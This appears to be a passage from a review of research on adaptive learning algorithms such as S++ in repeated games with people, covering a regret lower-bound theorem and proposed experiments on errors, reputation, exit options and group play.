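One assumption is that the partner is "open-ended", meaning that if the learner commits to one expert forever, its average payoff approaches a value that does not depend on what happened before. This excludes Grim, as well as the partner in Crandall's proof who never forgives a wrong guess. But it is weaker than de Farias and Megiddo's assumption of flexibility, which also limits how long the learner has to wait for its average payoff to settle.

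When both players want to choose the same action, a partner that uses fictitious play will always follow the learner to a new action eventually, but the wait grows with the length of the history. If the partner has seen the learner play one action for 1,000 rounds, it needs about 1,000 rounds of the new action before it switches too.

The theorem says that for any number of actions N of at least three, there is a game in which every learner has some open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

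½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof uses a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The partner begins by choosing at random, so the learner averages 1/N whatever it does. What the partner does next depends on the kind of learner:

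- **A learner that eventually settles on one action:** The partner waits until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on it rewards only the action on which the learner was least likely to settle, by playing that action whenever the learner has just played it. The learner probably never tries it again and keeps averaging 1/N, when it could have had 1.
- **A learner that never stops switching:** The partner knows the algorithm and can predict how long the learner is likely to stay with each action. It plays at random until that time has passed and would match the learner only afterwards. The learner almost always leaves too soon, although any action would have averaged 1 in the long run.

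Chance could also determine whether a learner ever settles. One of the two partners still causes at least the regret in the formula, but in this case that partner's strategy may be one that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner can avoid regret with all computable partners.

None of this contradicts S++'s success with a particular group of people. The proof constructs a harmful partner for each learner from complete knowledge of how that learner works, whereas the participants in 2014 did not know S++'s rules and could not predict when it would change experts. The theorem also concerns average payoffs in an endless game, so it sets no limit on what a learner can earn in fifty rounds. It applies to any strategy, including a person's, so it does not imply that machines must do worse than people.

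Success with one population does not guarantee success with all partners. An algorithm that does well with students who have never played against it may do worse once people have studied it, and that becomes more likely if many people deal with the same program.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only for good reasons. For example, a partner might choose the simplest of the strategies that do best against the behaviour it expects. This would exclude many of the strange partners that can be constructed in proofs, but still allow partners who learn. They leave designing a learner with guarantees under this assumption to future work.

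### What the games leave out

The 2014 study used only a few games, and all of them are simplified in the same ways. Each player knows both sets of payoffs and sees the other's moves correctly. The players do not know each other's past, cannot leave, and deal with only one partner at a time.

Crandall's tests with errors in the payoff information suggest that S++ can cope without knowing its partner's exact payoffs, but its partners in those tests were other algorithms. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines*, people saw only their own current cost, which provides some evidence of how people act with a machine when they lack a full payoff table. A fair comparison would have to give people and programs the same incomplete table and include pairs of people. The outcome is hard to predict because S++ would lose its reliable list of compromises, but people would also find it harder to guess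 what a partner might accept.

Misread actions could be a more serious problem for S++, because its trigger strategies punish the first profitable defection. If the computer reverses one move in eight, two players who always mean to cooperate will defect by accident 12 or 13 times between them in fifty rounds. People adjust to such errors by being more forgiving. In Fudenberg and colleagues' games with errors, people cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors.

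Rand and Fudenberg found that when people could see what a partner had intended, they cooperated about as much as in games without errors. Both experiments used only human pairs, so they do not show how people and S++ would handle errors when playing each other. A study could reverse moves at the same announced rate for people and programs, and reveal the intended moves in half the games. If S++ did poorly only when intentions were hidden, the cause would be how it interprets defections.

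Participants in 2014 did not know who their partners were, so reputation played no part. The experiments with bot labels show that people have expectations about machines in general, which is different from knowing how a particular program has behaved. A study of reputation would give participants an accurate record of their partner's earlier games, whether the partner was a human or a machine. S++ might be able to skip some of its early bargaining if it had a good record. People who saw that a partner had a record of bullying might resist, or might decide that resistance is useless.

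The evidence on leaving comes mainly from what people told Oudah and colleagues about playing again, rather than from real choices. An option to leave would change which deals S++ can enforce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who expects to average 0.40 with someone else would leave rather than accept S++'s lopsided deal, which gives the partner only 0.30. A defector could also leave to escape punishment. A suitable experiment would let either player end the pairing after any round, draw new partners from a pool of people and programs, and compare earnings over the whole session.

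Studies by Mutzner and colleagues and by Makovi and colleagues provide direct evidence for groups, but they concern labels more than learning. Neither tested whether a learner such as S++ does as well as a person in the same position.

Cooperation is riskier in a group if it depends on everyone. If each partner is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect, a player's chance of lasting cooperation is one in two with one partner and one in eight with three. Martinez Martinez and Normann found that group size affects how often people cooperate in such dilemmas, although the effect is smaller when the payoffs produce little cooperation anyway. S++ would also need a different way to punish, because defecting to punish one member of a group usually hurts the others too. A study of groups would have to vary the number of programs in groups of the same size, include groups made up only of people,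 and let players see what each member did.
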